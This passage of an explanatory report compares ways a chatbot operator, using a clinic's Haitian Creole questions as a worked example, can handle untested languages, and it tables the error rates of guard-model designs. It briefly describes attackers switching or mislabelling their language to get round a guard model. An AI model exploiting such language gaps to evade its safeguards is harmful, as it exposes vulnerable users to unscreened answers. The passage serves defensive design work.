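An operator can also accept messages in untested languages but handle them differently. All four methods below start with a language detector, so its mistakes affect them too, though most of those mistakes now cause an inconvenience rather than a rejection. No published study appears to have measured how well any of the four works in a chatbot. The examples use invented numbers and the same imaginary year as before, in which the Miami clinic receives 1,000 questions in Haitian Creole. If the chatbot answered every question, 40 people would come to harm, compared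 with 26 if the clinic blocked every question and offered an interpreter line.

#### Answering with a warning

The chatbot answers in Creole and adds a fixed notice that nobody has tested it in that language, along with the interpreter line's number. A professional translator writes the notice once, so it doesn't depend on the untested model. After that, the notice costs almost nothing per message. It should appear before the answer, because a frightened parent may stop reading as soon as she sees a dose.

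Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people call the interpreter line after reading the warning, and 1 percent of them come to harm. The other 700 rely on the chatbot, and 4 percent of them come to harm, as before. In total, 31 people come to harm, fewer than with no warning but more than with a block. If nobody calls the line, the warning prevents no harm. It also has no effect on someone who chose the language to get a harmful answer.

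People may also ignore a warning they see every time. The clinic could show it only for medical questions, but would then have to recognise those questions in Creole.

#### Asking the person to confirm the language

When the detector is uncertain or reports an unlisted language, the chatbot can show buttons asking which language the person is using. Each button should give the language's name in that language, such as "Español" or "Kreyòl ayisyen", and the person should be able to choose more than one. The service then saves the answer for the rest of the conversation, so a person who mixes English and Spanish isn't asked again after every message.

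In the earlier example of an English-only service with a million messages, the filter wrongly rejected 10,395 English messages. If the service instead asked those senders whether they were writing in English, and 90 percent confirmed, only about 1,040 messages would go unanswered. This would add one step for each person asked and require a small change to the software.

Asking users to confirm their language helps correct the detector's mistakes, but it doesn't stop deliberate misuse unless a guard model also screens the message, because an attacker can press "English" and continue in Zulu. Confirmation doesn't make the answers safer either, so someone who truthfully chooses Creole still needs a warning, referral to a person or a limited service.

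#### Passing the person to an interpreter or staff member

The chatbot shows a fixed notice in the person's language, then sends the conversation and the likely language to someone who can help. The notice should give the expected waiting time and say what to do in an emergency. If the detector labels Creole as French, the wrong interpreter may answer, so the person should be able to correct the label before the chatbot sends the conversation.

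At ten minutes each, the clinic's 1,000 Creole questions would take about 167 hours of an interpreter's time a year, plus the time of any nurse who has to join the call. A clinic that takes federal money must already provide interpreters, so some of this cost isn't new. The operator of a free public chatbot with millions of users could be unable to afford it.

Handing the conversation over to a person gives the safest answers of the four methods, but only while someone is available. It can also be slow, and some users will leave before anyone replies. Users who don't trust the authorities may not want to speak to a person at all.

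Unlike a block, handovers also let the clinic keep the questions and the nurse's answers, with patients' consent, and later use them to test the chatbot in Creole.

#### Limiting only high-risk functions

The operator can let the chatbot handle low-risk tasks in an untested language and send the rest to a person. The clinic might allow questions in Creole about opening hours, directions and appointments, but not about symptoms or medicines. The clinic would need to sort the chatbot's tasks by how much harm a wrong answer could do, then test whether the software separates the low-risk tasks from the others.

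Suppose 600 of the 1,000 questions are practical, and wrong answers to them harm two people. The clinic sends the other 400, which are medical, to the interpreter line. If all 26 harms that remain under a full block come from medical questions, the total is 28. That is two more than with a full block, but 600 people get an answer straight away.

The weakness is that the sorting software has to recognise medical questions in a language nobody has tested. If it misses a tenth of these questions and the chatbot answers them, the total in this example rises to about 29. The total would rise much more if the missed questions were the most dangerous ones, such as those that use a local name for a poison.

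An operator can avoid this problem in an untested language by replacing free text with fixed options. The clinic's website, for example, could offer buttons for opening hours and appointments, with answers that a translator has written in advance. The chat model would then produce no Creole text. Buttons are less useful than a conversation, but they are cheap and the staff can check every word. For an AI agent, the operator can also disable particular tools, such as the one that sends repeat prescriptions, whenever the conversation is in an unlisted language.

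### How the options compare

An operator can combine these designs, for example by using a guard model in the languages it handles well and handing over requests in other languages. The table gives the best available evidence for each design separately. The error rates come from different tests, so they indicate the size of the problem but can't be used to rank the designs. "No evidence" means no published measurement appears to exist.

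| Design | Languages covered | Errors | Delay | Cost | Effect on speakers of unlisted languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full restriction | Only those on the list | In one test, would reject about one mixed-language message in eight | 8 to 243 milliseconds for LLM Guard's detector | Free detectors exist; running cost: no evidence | They lose the service |
| Guard model | 17 in HaloGuard 2.0's test | Misses 5 to 22% of harmful answers and flags 5 to 13% of harmless ones | 0.37 milliseconds per token | Free models exist; running cost: no evidence | They can use the service, with more errors in languages such as Hindi |
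| Reading internal activity | 53 in OmniGuard's test | Wrong about 14% of the time in low-resource languages; false-alarm rate by language: no evidence | Almost none | Small classifier, but needs an open model; running cost: no evidence | They can use the service if the chat model understands them |
| Translation before screening | 132 in X-Guard's test | Wrong about 30% of the time overall and 3% in English | No evidence | Two extra models for most messages; amount: no evidence | They can use the service, but slang and mixed text may cause wrong decisions |
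| Partial restriction | Any that the detector can label or the person can select | No evidence | No evidence | Translated notices and staff time; amount: no evidence | They keep part of the service or reach a person; effect on harm: no evidence |
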